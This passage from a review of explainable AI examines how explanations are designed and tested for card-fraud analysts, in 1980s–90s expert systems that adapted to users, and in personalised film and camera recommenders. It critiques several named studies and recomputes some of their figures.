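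In December 2024, Mill and colleagues combined scenario-based design with SAGE. They merged two independent real-world sources into one realistic scenario of predicting card fraud. They then used SAGE to identify the criteria an explanation method would have to meet in that scenario. This revealed gaps in the design of current methods, which suggested what to develop further.

In an invented example of how the steps fit together, an analyst at an online electronics shop opens an order for three phones on the last Friday in November. The customer is new, the delivery address differs from the billing address, and forty more orders are waiting. In this setting, the analyst needs an explanation that can be read in seconds without scrolling. The audience knows a lot about fraud but very little about machine learning, so the explanation should name the mismatched addresses in plain words instead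 of giving a variable's code. The analyst's goals are to decide whether the cardholder placed the order and, if that is unclear, to know what to check. As for ethics, the explanation should make it obvious when a score is high mainly because the customer is new, since honest customers also place first orders.

A standard SHAP chart would meet few of these requirements. It would rank the variables by their contributions, but if five of them described the address, it would list them separately. It would not suggest what to check or show that being a new customer is weak evidence of dishonesty. A designer could fix the first problem by adding up the contributions of related variables, which SHAP allows. Fixing the other two requires information that SHAP does not produce, such as the checks available to the analyst and the rate of fraud among new customers.

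Mill and colleagues produced a post-hoc explanation, which is added after the model has given its output. This is surprising because they had recommended models that are explainable by design for high-stakes decisions, and a wrongly blocked card can be serious. Their 2023 paper suggests a practical reason. A model that is explainable by design has to handle all four problems of fraud detection. A post-hoc method can leave three of them to the underlying model and only has to work in real time. But the analyst then has to trust both that the model is accurate and that the explanation describes it faithfully.

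The evaluation was functionally grounded, meaning it tested the explanation without human participants. The University of Surrey's *Eleanor Mill* profile reports that the explanation "represents real-world requirements more accurately than established models". This result is modest because Mill and colleagues took the requirements from their own scenario and then developed an explanation to meet them, which gave it an advantage over methods not designed for that scenario. The result does not show that any analyst understood more or made better decisions. Gould (2025), in the university's press release *Are we trusting AI too much?*, says that explanations in text or graphics should enable users to make informed decisions. The work aimed for this but did not measure it.

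Mill and colleagues at least evaluated the explanations themselves, which much of the field does not do. *Methodological Challenges in Explainable AI for Fraud Detection*, a review of 49 articles, found that more than 80% used the model's predictive performance as a stand-in for the quality of its explanations. Predictive performance doesn't measure that quality, because a model can be excellent at detecting fraud and still produce useless explanations.

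### Scoring explanation methods by formula

In March 2026, Mestre and colleagues published a more mechanical way to choose an explanation. Their Explainability Solution Space scores each method for three groups: compliance staff and regulators, users, and developers. They applied it to the bank detector described above, which has 200 milliseconds to process a payment and produce any explanation. The detector is a representative profile, not a system run by a particular bank.

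They start by rating five methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. Counterfactual explanations, for example, get 5 for comprehensibility and 5 for actionability (how far the reader can act on them), but only 2 for auditability and 3 for traceability. They get 4 for fidelity to the model, 3 for usefulness in debugging and 3 for efficiency. Fixed weights turn these ratings into three scores:

compliance = 0.6 × auditability + 0.4 × traceability = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4

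users = 0.6 × comprehensibility + 0.4 × actionability = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.0

developers = 0.5 × fidelity + 0.4 × debugging + 0.1 × efficiency = 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 3.5

Mestre and colleagues then adjust the scores for context. Because the detector can block a payment without asking a person first, they multiply every method's compliance score by 1.15 and its user score by 1.10, capping both at 5. This gives counterfactuals a compliance score of 2.76, while their user score stays at 5. The combined score weights compliance and users at 0.4 each and developers at 0.2, so counterfactuals score 0.4 × 2.76 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 3.80.

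| Method | Compliance | Users | Developers | Combined | Efficiency rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that imitate the whole model | 5.00 | 2.86 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 2 |
| SHAP | 3.91 | 3.30 | 4.90 | 3.86 | 4 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.76 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3 |
| LIME | 2.76 | 4.40 | 3.50 | 3.56 | 3 |
| Similar past cases | 2.30 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.52 | 3 |

(Mestre and colleagues print 4.70 as SHAP's developer score, but their formula gives 4.90, which raises its combined score from 3.82 to 3.86. The order stays the same.)

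They recommend running SHAP on every payment, since it takes less than 50 milliseconds. Counterfactuals take about 100 milliseconds, and the bank would produce them only for blocked payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews. Once a week, the bank would extract a set of rules describing the whole model for its auditors. This split is sensible, since auditors need a global explanation and customers need a local one.

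The scores are less informative than they appear. Mestre and colleagues based the ratings on published literature and expert judgement, and call the weights "first-order approximations" that still need proper studies of what people want. No analyst, customer or auditor supplied any of the ratings or weights. The combined scores are also so close that changing one rating can change the order. If SHAP's comprehensibility were rated 4 instead of 3, its combined score would be 4.13 and it would rank first. If it were rated 2, SHAP would score 3.60 and drop to third.

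The adjustment for context is meant to reflect users' greater needs, but it also has the odd effect of ranking SHAP above counterfactuals, one of the two methods that suit users best. Before the adjustment, counterfactuals score 3.66 and SHAP 3.54. The multiplier for users then raises SHAP's user score but can't raise that of counterfactuals, which is already at the maximum.

To account for computing demands, Mestre and colleagues divide each combined score by a "cost", defined as one divided by the method's efficiency rating. This is the same as multiplying the score by the rating, and it puts SHAP well ahead. But the combined scores all fall between 3.5 and 3.9, while the efficiency ratings are 2, 3 or 4, so the ratings almost entirely determine the ranking. Any of the five methods would have come first if it had been the only one rated 4 for efficiency.

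The speed of the explanation may not matter much to the analyst. The bank has to approve or block the payment within 200 milliseconds, but an analyst who later spends most of a minute reviewing it won't notice whether the explanation took 50 milliseconds or 500. The time limit applies to the explanation only if the bank insists on producing it together with the decision.

Mestre and colleagues report that their method gave much the same recommendation in an earlier case, which involved predicting which employees will leave a company. They take this as preliminary evidence that the recommendation generalises. However, they used the same formulas and multipliers and largely the same ratings in both cases, so agreement was close to guaranteed. The similar recommendations for a personnel department and a fraud team might equally mean that the method, which is meant to fit explanations to their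 context, isn't very sensitive to context.

They are more convincing about the framework's limits. They acknowledge that the user score lumps together analysts, who want detailed evidence, and customer service agents, who need a short reason to give a cardholder. From their sample counterfactual, the cardholder would learn that the payment would have gone through if the amount had been below £120 and the merchant's country had matched the registered location, information that would help an honest customer but also a thief.

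### Seven conditions and three analysts

Amarasinghe and colleagues asked whether explanations improve analysts' decisions. Their participants were the only three professional fraud analysts available for this work at the partner organisation. The analysts reviewed real orders from the retailer described earlier, 500 in each of seven conditions.

In one condition they saw only the order details and the card or account history. In another they also saw the model's risk score. Three conditions each added an explanation of that score from a different feature attribution method: LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees) or TreeInterpreter, which follows an order's path through the trees and records how each branch changes the score. All three showed the six most important inputs, in red if they pushed the score towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away.

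The last two conditions were placebos. One presented randomly chosen inputs as if they were the explanation, and the other presented irrelevant inputs, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of the customer's IP address. If the placebos worked as well as the real explanations, the benefit could not come from the explanations' content.

The condition with a score but no explanation is essential. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment for lacking one. In that experiment, five anaesthetists who had a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation were better at predicting low blood oxygen than anaesthetists who had neither, so the prediction alone may have produced the whole improvement.

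Analysts could approve an order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that the senior colleague always decides correctly but takes ten minutes, and added that time to the decision time.

They measured mistakes in money. Suppose a genuine order is worth *v*. The retailer earns *v* now and, on their estimate, another 3*v* from the customer's later orders, so approving it brings in 4*v*. If the analyst declines it, there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later orders, for an expected loss of 0.5*v* + 0.1 × 3*v* = 0.8*v*. Approving a fraudulent order costs 3*v*, which covers the lost goods, the fees, possible penalties from card processors and the risk of attracting more thieves. The result is a percentage:

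revenue lost = (0.8 × value of genuine orders declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine orders)

If a retailer receives 100 orders of $100 each and 15 are fraudulent, it could earn 85 × $400 = $34,000. An analyst with 90% accuracy loses $800 of that (2.4%) if all ten errors are genuine orders declined, but $3,000 (8.8%) if they are all frauds approved.

These weights are also estimates, but they have a firmer basis than those of Mestre and colleagues. The 3*v* for later orders came from data showing that customers returned 2.3 times in a year on average, and the cost of a missed fraud came from consulting the analysts. The 50% was a guess, because the data could not show how often a declined customer pays with another card. Amarasinghe and colleagues varied the values and found that their conclusions held.

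| What the analyst saw | Revenue lost | Average time (seconds) | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
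| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score cut the average time by 28 seconds, about 22 of which came from analysts escalating fewer orders, at ten minutes per escalation. Accuracy rose by almost six percentage points because analysts declined fewer genuine customers. The revenue lost hardly changed, because they caught about the same share of frauds as before, and declining a genuine customer costs about a quarter as much as approving a fraud.

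None of the three explanations made a statistically significant difference to revenue lost, accuracy or escalations compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP slowed analysts down by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14, and both delays were statistically significant. The placebos led to similar decisions.

The explanations did raise analysts' confidence. Analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, as Amarasinghe and colleagues report in a longer version of the paper. They also gave the information a high rating 68% of the time with LIME, compared with 54% for the score alone. LIME had the best ratings and the worst financial result, although the latter could be due to chance. Analysts noticed that the placebos were poor and rated the information much lower, but they did not escalate more orders or perform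 measurably worse.

The experiment had only three analysts and, with 15% fraud, about 75 fraudulent orders per condition. The fall in frauds caught from 49% to 39% amounts to seven or eight orders. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not rule out a real harm or a modest benefit.

All the analysts also saw the order details first, then the score, then the explanations. Practice may therefore account for some of the speedup that seemed to come from the score, but not for the slowdown that followed, since practice should have made the analysts faster with explanations too. The comparison with the placebos is weaker because TreeSHAP was the first explanation shown and the placebos were the last. By then the analysts may have learned to ignore whatever appeared in that part of the screen.

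### Why an earlier experiment found the opposite

Jesus and colleagues had run a similar experiment in 2021 with the same retailer and the same three analysts, and reached a different conclusion. In that experiment the score made analysts faster but much less accurate than the order details alone. Explanations then recovered much of the lost accuracy, at the price of some of the speed. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included Jesus and three others from the earlier study, made it more like the real job:

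| | 2021 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, as in the real queue |
| Analyst's options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Measure of correct decisions | Accuracy and related rates | Revenue lost |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random and irrelevant inputs |
| Orders per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
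| Questions after each decision | Only about explanations | The same in every condition |

The new measure matters because someone can be highly accurate without catching any fraud. When 15% of orders are fraudulent, someone who approves every order is right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than in any condition of the 2024 experiment. If fraudulent and genuine orders had the same average value, that person would lose 13% of the possible revenue.

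But the measure cannot be the whole reason, because the results for accuracy changed too. In 2021 the score reduced accuracy and explanations restored it, whereas in 2024 the score increased accuracy and explanations made no difference. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the artificial share of fraud affected the analysts' judgement. As professionals, the analysts expected most orders in their queue to be genuine, but in 2021 half the orders were fraudulent.

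The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a score of 550 normally means a 15% chance of fraud. In a set of orders where half are fraudulent, the same score means a 50% chance. An analyst who still read 550 as a 15% chance would approve far too many frauds, and anything that made the analyst look at the order again, including an explanation, might correct some of those mistakes. If so, the explanations in 2021 helped to correct mistakes that the experiment itself had caused. This remains a conjecture, because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once and the analysts had more practice the second time.

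### What the analysts needed

LIME and SHAP are general-purpose methods that can explain a loan refusal or a medical diagnosis as readily as a suspicious order. The experiment suggests several reasons why their explanations did not help here. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the model may pick up on the same signals the analysts would notice themselves, so an expert would learn nothing new from a list of them. The analysts also see the orders the model is least sure about, and a chart can accurately show why an order scored 560 without showing whether the cardholder placed it.

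In interviews afterwards, the analysts said they would have found it more useful to be able to check an explanation easily against the rest of the data and see whether it agreed with their own or their team's past decisions. They also wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been for previous orders. One suggested putting all the important points in a single window to avoid scrolling. Much of this concerns the screen and the analysts' own records, which no attribution method would change, however faithful to the model.

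The three analysts also used the explanations differently. One used them to find data worth a closer look, if they generally agreed with the analyst's own experience. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read and double-checked them, and expected to work faster after coming to trust them. All three had the same job and the same screen, so a specification that defined the audience only as "fraud analyst" would have missed these differences.

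The job also changes. The analysts said that managers frequently tell them what to aim for, and that the criteria depend on the client and the season. On Black Friday, for example, they may have to work through orders faster than usual. Mill and colleagues describe the factors in SAGE's setting as fixed in advance, but a specification written for these analysts could become wrong within months.

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop explanations for particular uses instead of relying on general-purpose methods. Their experiment gives good reason to doubt that three popular general-purpose methods help experienced fraud analysts, but it did not include an explanation designed for the job, so it can't show that one would do better. It also did not test counterfactuals or similar past cases, the two methods that Mestre and colleagues score highest for users. Explanations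 might help less experienced analysts more, or analysts who get regular feedback on their mistakes, as the three analysts in the experiment said they do in their normal work.

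## Expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s that adapted to the user

The charts in the fraud experiments did not vary with what each analyst already knew. Researchers had built programs that adapted to the user's knowledge long before the term XAI existed. These programs were parts of expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules, and apply it to individual cases to give advice.

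### From translated rules to reasons

MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, advised doctors on treating infections. When it asked for a fact, the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN printed the rules that had led to the question. Typing HOW printed the rules behind a conclusion. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, traces this facility to a debugging aid. Every user got the same answer. In systems of this kind, the answer could include rules that existed only to make the program run efficiently.

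A more serious problem was that the rules did not include the reasons behind them. One MYCIN rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under seven. The drug discolours young children's teeth, but MYCIN could apply the rule without storing that fact, so no trace could reveal it. A doctor has to know the reason to decide that treating a dangerous infection is worth the risk of stained teeth.

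William Swartout ran into the same problem with a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows tried the program and asked questions aloud. Some asked how it had calculated something, and others asked why it had made a recommendation, such as temporarily cutting the dose. The program produced explanations by translating its code into English, which answered only the first kind of question. Its explanation of checking a patient's thyroid function described adding a condition to one list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The lists were only for record-keeping, and users had to infer that the dose would go down.

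*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) points out that people can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. Similarly, a programmer knows the reasons for each step, but the finished program doesn't need them to run. Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the digitalis adviser and recorded how it did so.

XPLAIN started with a set of medical facts and a set of general principles. One fact was that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis can each disturb the heart's rhythm in the same dangerous way. One principle was that a patient should get less of a drug if they have a condition that makes its harmful effect more likely. XPLAIN searched the facts for conditions that fitted this principle, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote code to check for each and reduce the dose of digitalis.

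When a user asked why the digitalis adviser asked for the potassium level, XPLAIN looked up the principle behind that step and filled in the facts that had matched it. It explained that low potassium and digitalis both raise the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, so the adviser reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the user then asked the same question about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that noted the similarity to potassium and left out what the user had just read.

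Swartout attributes the better explanations mainly to the record of reasons, since the routines that produced the English were much like the old ones. In Zhong's formulation, XPLAIN improved the evidence that any tailoring has to work with. The method doesn't carry over easily to the credit and fraud models in earlier sections, because those models learn their weights from past cases instead of having them set by a programmer whose reasons could be recorded.

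Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had twenty practising auditors evaluate an expert system's output. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes to the system more than other types of explanation did. Ye and Johnson expect the same in other fields where decisions matter a great deal and are hard to check. However, users who accept advice more readily do not necessarily rely on it appropriately, and a persuasive justification for bad advice would do the most damage in those fields.

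### User models, and how TAILOR used one

A program can leave out what a user already knows only if it has a user model, a stored estimate of what the user knows, wants or is like. Southwick describes several early ways of building one. The program UMFE asked whether the user understood a concept and, if so, assumed that the user also understood related concepts of equal importance. Other systems started from a stereotype, such as "novice", and corrected it as they collected more information about the user. Some inferred the model entirely from the user's behaviour. Southwick warns that such a system may suddenly change how it responds without the user knowing why. Users may then start giving whatever answers produce the responses they want, so that the model no longer describes them.

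Most early systems used this information to decide how much to explain. In *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise* (1988), Cécile Paris used it to decide what kind of information to give. Paris compared encyclopedia entries for adults and for children on devices such as telephones, and found that they differed in what they explained as well as how much. The adult entries mostly described an object's parts, while the children's entries mostly described how it worked.

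Paris's program, TAILOR, had two strategies for describing an object. With the parts strategy, it identified the object, then listed and described its components. With the process strategy, it followed the chain of causes and effects in its knowledge base from the start of the object's operation to the end. The user model recorded which objects the reader knew about and whether the reader understood basic concepts such as electricity. TAILOR started with the parts strategy if the reader knew about that kind of object or about most of the parts that mattered to its operation, and with the process strategy otherwise.

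For a telephone, the two descriptions went roughly like this:

| Reader who knows about microphones and loudspeakers | Reader who knows about neither |
|---|---|
| A telephone transmits sound. It has a housing, a transmitter, a receiver, a cord, a line and a dialling mechanism. The transmitter is a microphone with a small diaphragm, and the receiver is a loudspeaker. | A telephone transmits sound. When someone speaks into the transmitter, this produces a varying current. The current flows along the line to the receiver, which turns it back into sound. |

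The first description is useless to someone who has never heard of a microphone, because it explains the transmitter by calling it a microphone. An expert can work out the second description from the first, but not the first from the second, because the second omits the diaphragm and the dialling mechanism.

Many people fall between these two readers. Suppose someone knows about loudspeakers but not microphones. TAILOR could begin with the parts, switch to the process strategy at the transmitter to explain how sound makes the diaphragm vibrate and so varies the current, and then return to the parts. It could also begin with the process and switch to the parts strategy for a component the reader knew. Because TAILOR chose a strategy for each component, nobody had to write a separate description for every kind of reader. Five components, each either known or unknown, would require 32 descriptions.

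The encyclopedias Paris studied show what writers do, which is only indirect evidence of what helps readers. Adults and children also differ in many ways besides how much they know about telephones. Without a test of whether matching descriptions to readers helps, we can't rule out that everybody learns more from a description of the process.

### Using the conversation so far

A user model can be wrong, and even a good explanation may leave the user with questions. The system in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) therefore recorded the goal of each explanation, the plan it used to achieve that goal, and its assumptions about the user. It could use this record to interpret the user's next question.

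In *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report of a project that developed this approach, Paris gives an example from a program that advised people on improving their code. A user wanted code that was easier to maintain, and the program recommended replacing one command with another. When the user asked "Why?", the program answered that the replacement makes code easier to maintain, and the user asked "Why?" again.

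The second question could mean "Why do you want to make my code easier to maintain?" or "Why does this replacement make it easier to maintain?" MYCIN would have taken it the first way, but most people would mean the second. The program chose the second because its record showed that it had just told the user the replacement would make the code easier to maintain. It answered that the new command can be used more generally than the old one. When the user later responded to a definition with "Huh?", the program gave examples instead of repeating the definition.

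The earlier conversation can also change the answer to a clear question. *Generating Explanation in Context* (Carenini and Moore, 1993) describes a medical information system whose explanations take account of its earlier ones. Moore's *Indexing and Exploiting a Discourse History to Generate Context-Sensitive Explanations* reproduces an exchange with a patient education system about two migraine drugs. The user first asked for a description of Inderal. The system replied that Inderal is for prophylactic treatment, explained that this means preventing attacks or making them less frequent, and listed the drug's side effects, including depression, and who should avoid it.

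The user then asked for a description of Elavil. The answer began, "Like Inderal, Elavil is used for prophylactic treatment of migraine," and didn't explain "prophylactic" again. It added that Elavil is better than Inderal for patients who experience depression, because Elavil is an antidepressant, and then listed Elavil's other side effects.

Both answers came from the same plan for describing a drug, which required the drug's use, the reasons to avoid it and its side effects. Other uses and warnings were optional. The system could state Elavil's use directly or compare Elavil with a drug it had already described. It preferred the comparison, but could make it only if the record contained a drug with the same use. The system left out the definition of "prophylactic" because the record showed it had already given one.

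This assumes that the user understood the definition and still remembers it, which is reasonable one question later, but less so after twenty questions or the following week. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, recognised the problem and asked whether a system should remove things from its record of the conversation, and when information in that record should become part of the user model. They left both questions open.

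### What it cost, and what researchers tested

These systems took a lot of work to build. For the drug descriptions, researchers analysed transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, interviewed physicians, and wrote plans from the results. For XPLAIN, someone had to enter the medical facts and principles in a form the program could use, and the 1981 version covered only three of the conditions that make patients more sensitive to digitalis. TAILOR needed a list of parts and a chain of causes for every object. The user model needed entries for the same concepts, or the program would have nothing to compare with the explanation.

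Some of this work was reusable. Moore and Paris report using many of the same explanation plans in systems that diagnosed faults in a space station and in computer networks, and in one that helped doctors treat cardiac patients. But each new subject still needed its own facts, and often some new plans. Language models have since made the wording much easier to produce, but that does not by itself supply the facts or a reliable user model.

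The researchers rarely tested whether this work helped users. Moore did check one component of a system for training technicians to repair electronic equipment. The component looked for a student's earlier actions that resembled the current one, so that an explanation could refer back to them. The human tutor had referred back to similar actions in response to eight of 30 requests to justify a criticism, and the program picked the same actions in all eight cases. It also suggested three comparisons that the tutor hadn't made but judged correct and useful. This is good evidence that the program could choose comparisons as a tutor would, but nobody measured whether students learned more from them.

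Cawsey (1995), reviewing Moore's book *Participating in Explanatory Dialogues*, made the same criticism more generally. In the book, Moore assumed that adapting explanations to users would make them more effective, and did not discuss evaluation of the system. Cawsey, who also built explanation systems, said most people in the field shared this weakness and asked for studies comparing systems that adapt with systems that don't.

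Cawsey later took part in such a study, though it tested personalised health information instead of explanations of a program's reasoning. *Randomised trial of personalised computer based information for cancer patients* (Jones, Pearson and colleagues, 1999) studied 525 patients who were starting radiotherapy. It compared a computer system that used each patient's medical record with one that gave only general information, and with booklets. Patients preferred the personalised system, and more of them said they had learned something new from it. This is useful evidence, but only about satisfaction and perceived understanding.

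### Guessing what will be news to the user

Recent work on household robots has returned to the idea of remembering earlier conversations. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) observe that people often ask for an explanation because something surprised them. The person and the robot must then disagree about some fact or rule, or one must know something the other doesn't. Spillner and colleagues call this difference the uncommon ground, and think the explanation should reveal it.

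In one example, a robot puts a birthday cake on the patio because the cake has to stay cool, it is too big for the fridge, and it is cool outside. If the owner asks why the cake is there, "Because it has to stay cool" is true but unhelpful if the owner already knows that. An owner who thinks the cake would fit in the fridge needs to be told that it is too big, while one who knows that but thinks the hallway is just as cool needs to be told that the patio is cooler. The robot's decision and reasons are the same in both cases, so the most influential reason, which a feature attribution would put first, cannot be the best answer for both owners.

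Spillner and colleagues propose that the robot should estimate how likely it is that the owner already knows or accepts each fact and rule it used. In their illustration, a fact gets three stars if the owner told the robot about it, two if the robot knows that the owner has observed it, and one if it is a common fact that the owner has agreed with before. Rules are rated similarly, and a rule gets one star if the robot has used it before without the owner objecting. The robot then explains its decision with the fact or rule that has the fewest stars. If the owner has been in the kitchen but not outside, the patio temperature may have no stars, so the robot mentions that temperature.

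Expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s already left out of their explanations what the user knew. This proposal adds an estimate of how likely the user is to know or accept each reason, and it covers reasons the user rejects as well as those the user doesn't know. For example, the owner may know that the cake is too big for the fridge but consider the patio an unsuitable place for food. An explanation that identifies the rule then lets the owner correct it.

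The one-star cases are the weakest part, because an owner who didn't object last time may not have noticed where the robot put the food. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that several reasons may have no stars and that people change their minds. They also say that explanations in medicine and law may need to be consistent between users or give the complete reasoning, so they don't recommend this selective approach everywhere. For a refused loan, for example, the reason newest to the applicant might be minor.

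Their paper works through the cake example but reports no implementation or user study. The robot also needs its knowledge as explicit facts and rules, much as XPLAIN did. Spillner and colleagues think the framework could be applied to machine-learning models, but they don't show how. They say a test should measure whether users can find the source of the disagreement without asking several more questions or reading things they already know.

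## Film and music recommenders with personalised explanations

The systems in the previous section adapted their explanations to what a person knew. Recommender systems, which suggest items such as films or songs, can also adapt explanations to what the person likes. They are convenient for testing whether tailoring helps, because people can watch a recommended film and find out whether the explanation gave them the right impression.

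*Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) lists seven aims an explanation can have. The two that matter most here are effectiveness (helping people make good decisions) and persuasiveness (convincing them to try or buy something). If a streaming service recommends a slow film to someone who can't stand slow films, a persuasive explanation gets them to start watching, while an effective one helps them decide to skip it.

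Tintarev and Masthoff count a description of the item as an explanation, even if it leaves out how the system chose the item. "It is a funny comedy" can help someone decide whether to watch a film even if the system picked it because similar users had liked it. Soundness, or truthfulness about the model, is therefore separate from effectiveness.

### Measuring effectiveness by a change of mind

Tintarev and Masthoff measured the effectiveness of explanations using a method from Bilgic and Mooney, who had tested explanations of book recommendations in 2005. The user reads the explanation and rates how much they expect to like the item, then tries the item and rates it again. If the explanation was effective, the two ratings should be close. The explanation oversold the item if the first rating was too high and undersold it if that rating was too low.

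Here is an invented user who rates three films from 1 to 7, with either a detailed explanation of each film or a vague one:

| Film | Rating after watching | Rating before, detailed explanation | Difference | Rating before, vague explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | +2 | 4 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 | +1 |

The differences average zero for both explanations only because positive and negative errors cancel out. *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024) reports the same kind of average, so its values close to zero don't show that individual users judged the items well.

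Tintarev and Masthoff avoided this problem by ignoring the plus and minus signs. The average error is then 1.33 points for the detailed explanation and 0.67 for the vague one. This makes the vague explanation look twice as good, although the detailed one put the films in the right order and the vague one gave the user no way to choose between them. A guess in the middle of the scale can be wrong by at most three points, while a guess of 1 or 7 can be wrong by six. Tintarev and Masthoff recognised this weakness and advise researchers to publish the distribution of the ratings alongside the measure. Bilgic and Mooney also checked the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which would have favoured the detailed explanation here.

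### Four experiments with films and cameras

Tintarev and Masthoff ran two experiments on films, one on digital cameras and one on short films, with 46, 33, 47 and 48 participants. Nearly all of the design was the same each time. University students and staff stated which features mattered to them, such as a film's actors or a camera's zoom, and in the film experiments they also named their favourite actors, directors and genres. The software then showed them randomly chosen items, so that they would judge poor matches as well as good ones. Each participant saw one of three types of explanation:

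- **Baseline** explanations gave no features. For films, they stated whether the film was in a list of the most popular films on the Internet Movie Database. For cameras, they showed a bar chart of good, average and bad reviews.
- **Non-personalised** explanations gave features without regard to the user's interests. A film's explanation might give its genres and average rating, and every camera's gave its price, brand and type.
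- **Personalised** explanations gave the features that the user had called important. A film's explanation might name the leading actors and warn that the film belonged to "at least one genre you do not want to see". A camera's gave the user's own top three features.

Participants rated the item and the explanation from 1 to 7, and could answer "no opinion". In the first three experiments, they then read Amazon reviews of the item as a substitute for trying it. In the fourth, they watched the films, which lasted three to thirty minutes.

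| Experiment | Explanation | Rating of explanation | Average error in rating the item | "No opinion" of the item beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films 1 | Baseline | 2.38 | 1.38 | 8.8% |
| | Non-personalised | 2.50 | 1.14 | 7.2% |
| | Personalised | 3.09 | 1.40 | 3.1% |
| Films 2 | Non-personalised | 2.72 | 0.96 | 4.3% |
| | Personalised | 3.31 | 1.33 | 15.2% |
| Cameras | Baseline | 2.83 | 1.77 | 23.9% |
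| | Non-personalised | 2.38 | 1.14 | 16.7% |
| | Personalised | 3.27 | 1.88 | 1.6% |
| Short films, watched | Baseline | 2.55 | 1.09 | 28.9% |
| | Non-personalised | 3.51 | 1.78 | 7.0% |
| | Personalised | 3.21 | 1.69 | 11.4% |

(Tintarev and Masthoff left the baseline out of the second experiment's analysis because most of that group rushed through or dropped out.)

In the first three experiments, people liked the personalised explanations best but judged the items more accurately with the non-personalised ones. Tintarev and Masthoff's conclusion that personalisation was in most cases "clearly detrimental to effectiveness" is stronger than their results support. Only the camera experiment found statistically significant differences in both liking and accuracy. In the first film experiment only the difference in liking was significant, and in the second neither was. When people watched the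 films, the personalised explanations were slightly less popular than the non-personalised ones and led to slightly smaller errors. None of the experiments detected an improvement in people's judgement from personalisation, even when people clearly preferred it.

The camera averages leave out people who had no opinion. This could make the comparison misleading, because the non-personalised explanations left far more people undecided, and those people might have made large errors if forced to guess. But even if we count every "no opinion" as an error of three points, the average error is still clearly lower for the non-personalised explanations (about 1.45) than for the personalised ones (about 1.90). Personalised explanations made people readier to judge the cameras but made their judgements worse, much as extra information did in Belton and colleagues' credit experiment.

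The same adjustment matters more for the short films. The baseline had the smallest error there, but participants left more than a quarter of its ratings blank. Counting the blanks as three-point errors cuts its lead over the personalised explanations from 0.60 points to about 0.20. Its ratings were also bunched around the middle of the scale, which makes large errors less likely. These results therefore do not show that a film's place in a popularity list is more informative than its genre and cast.

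Having an explanation did help people form an opinion. In the last experiment, participants gave no opinion 36% of the time when they first rated each film by its title alone, and 16% of the time after reading an explanation.

### Why personalisation might not have helped

Tintarev and Masthoff offer several reasons for these results, and some fit the data better than others. They had suspected that personalisation did poorly with films because taste in films is subjective and a favourite actor can give a bad performance. They expected it to do better with cameras, which people can judge more objectively, but cameras produced the clearest evidence against personalisation.

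They also suggest that personalised explanations polarise people's expectations. Someone who learns that a film stars their favourite actor may expect to love it, then find that the actor has only a minor role. If so, people's initial ratings should be more spread out with personalised explanations. This was true for cameras and in the second film experiment, but in the other two experiments the ratings were less spread out. Disappointment can't be the main cause either, since on average people in every group liked the items more than they had expected.

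That underestimation may partly come from the Amazon reviews, which were overwhelmingly positive. For the cameras, 326 of the 370 reviews were good, so any explanation that raised expectations would have seemed accurate, whether or not the camera was any good. Having participants watch the films removed this problem, but Tintarev and Masthoff also had to switch to short films, so it is hard to tell which change affected the results.

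The switch probably explains why personalised explanations were no longer the favourites. Many of the short films were animations, and their explanations named the voice actors instead of characters such as Bugs Bunny. Participants complained that they didn't recognise the names. A feature that generally matters to someone can still be uninformative for a particular film.

People may also not know which information they need. Tintarev and Masthoff raise this possibility when they propose that future systems should learn what users need instead of asking them. Price, brand and type may give a better overall picture of a camera than the three features a buyer names. This would explain the camera result, but it is a conjecture, because nobody tested which features predicted people's final ratings.

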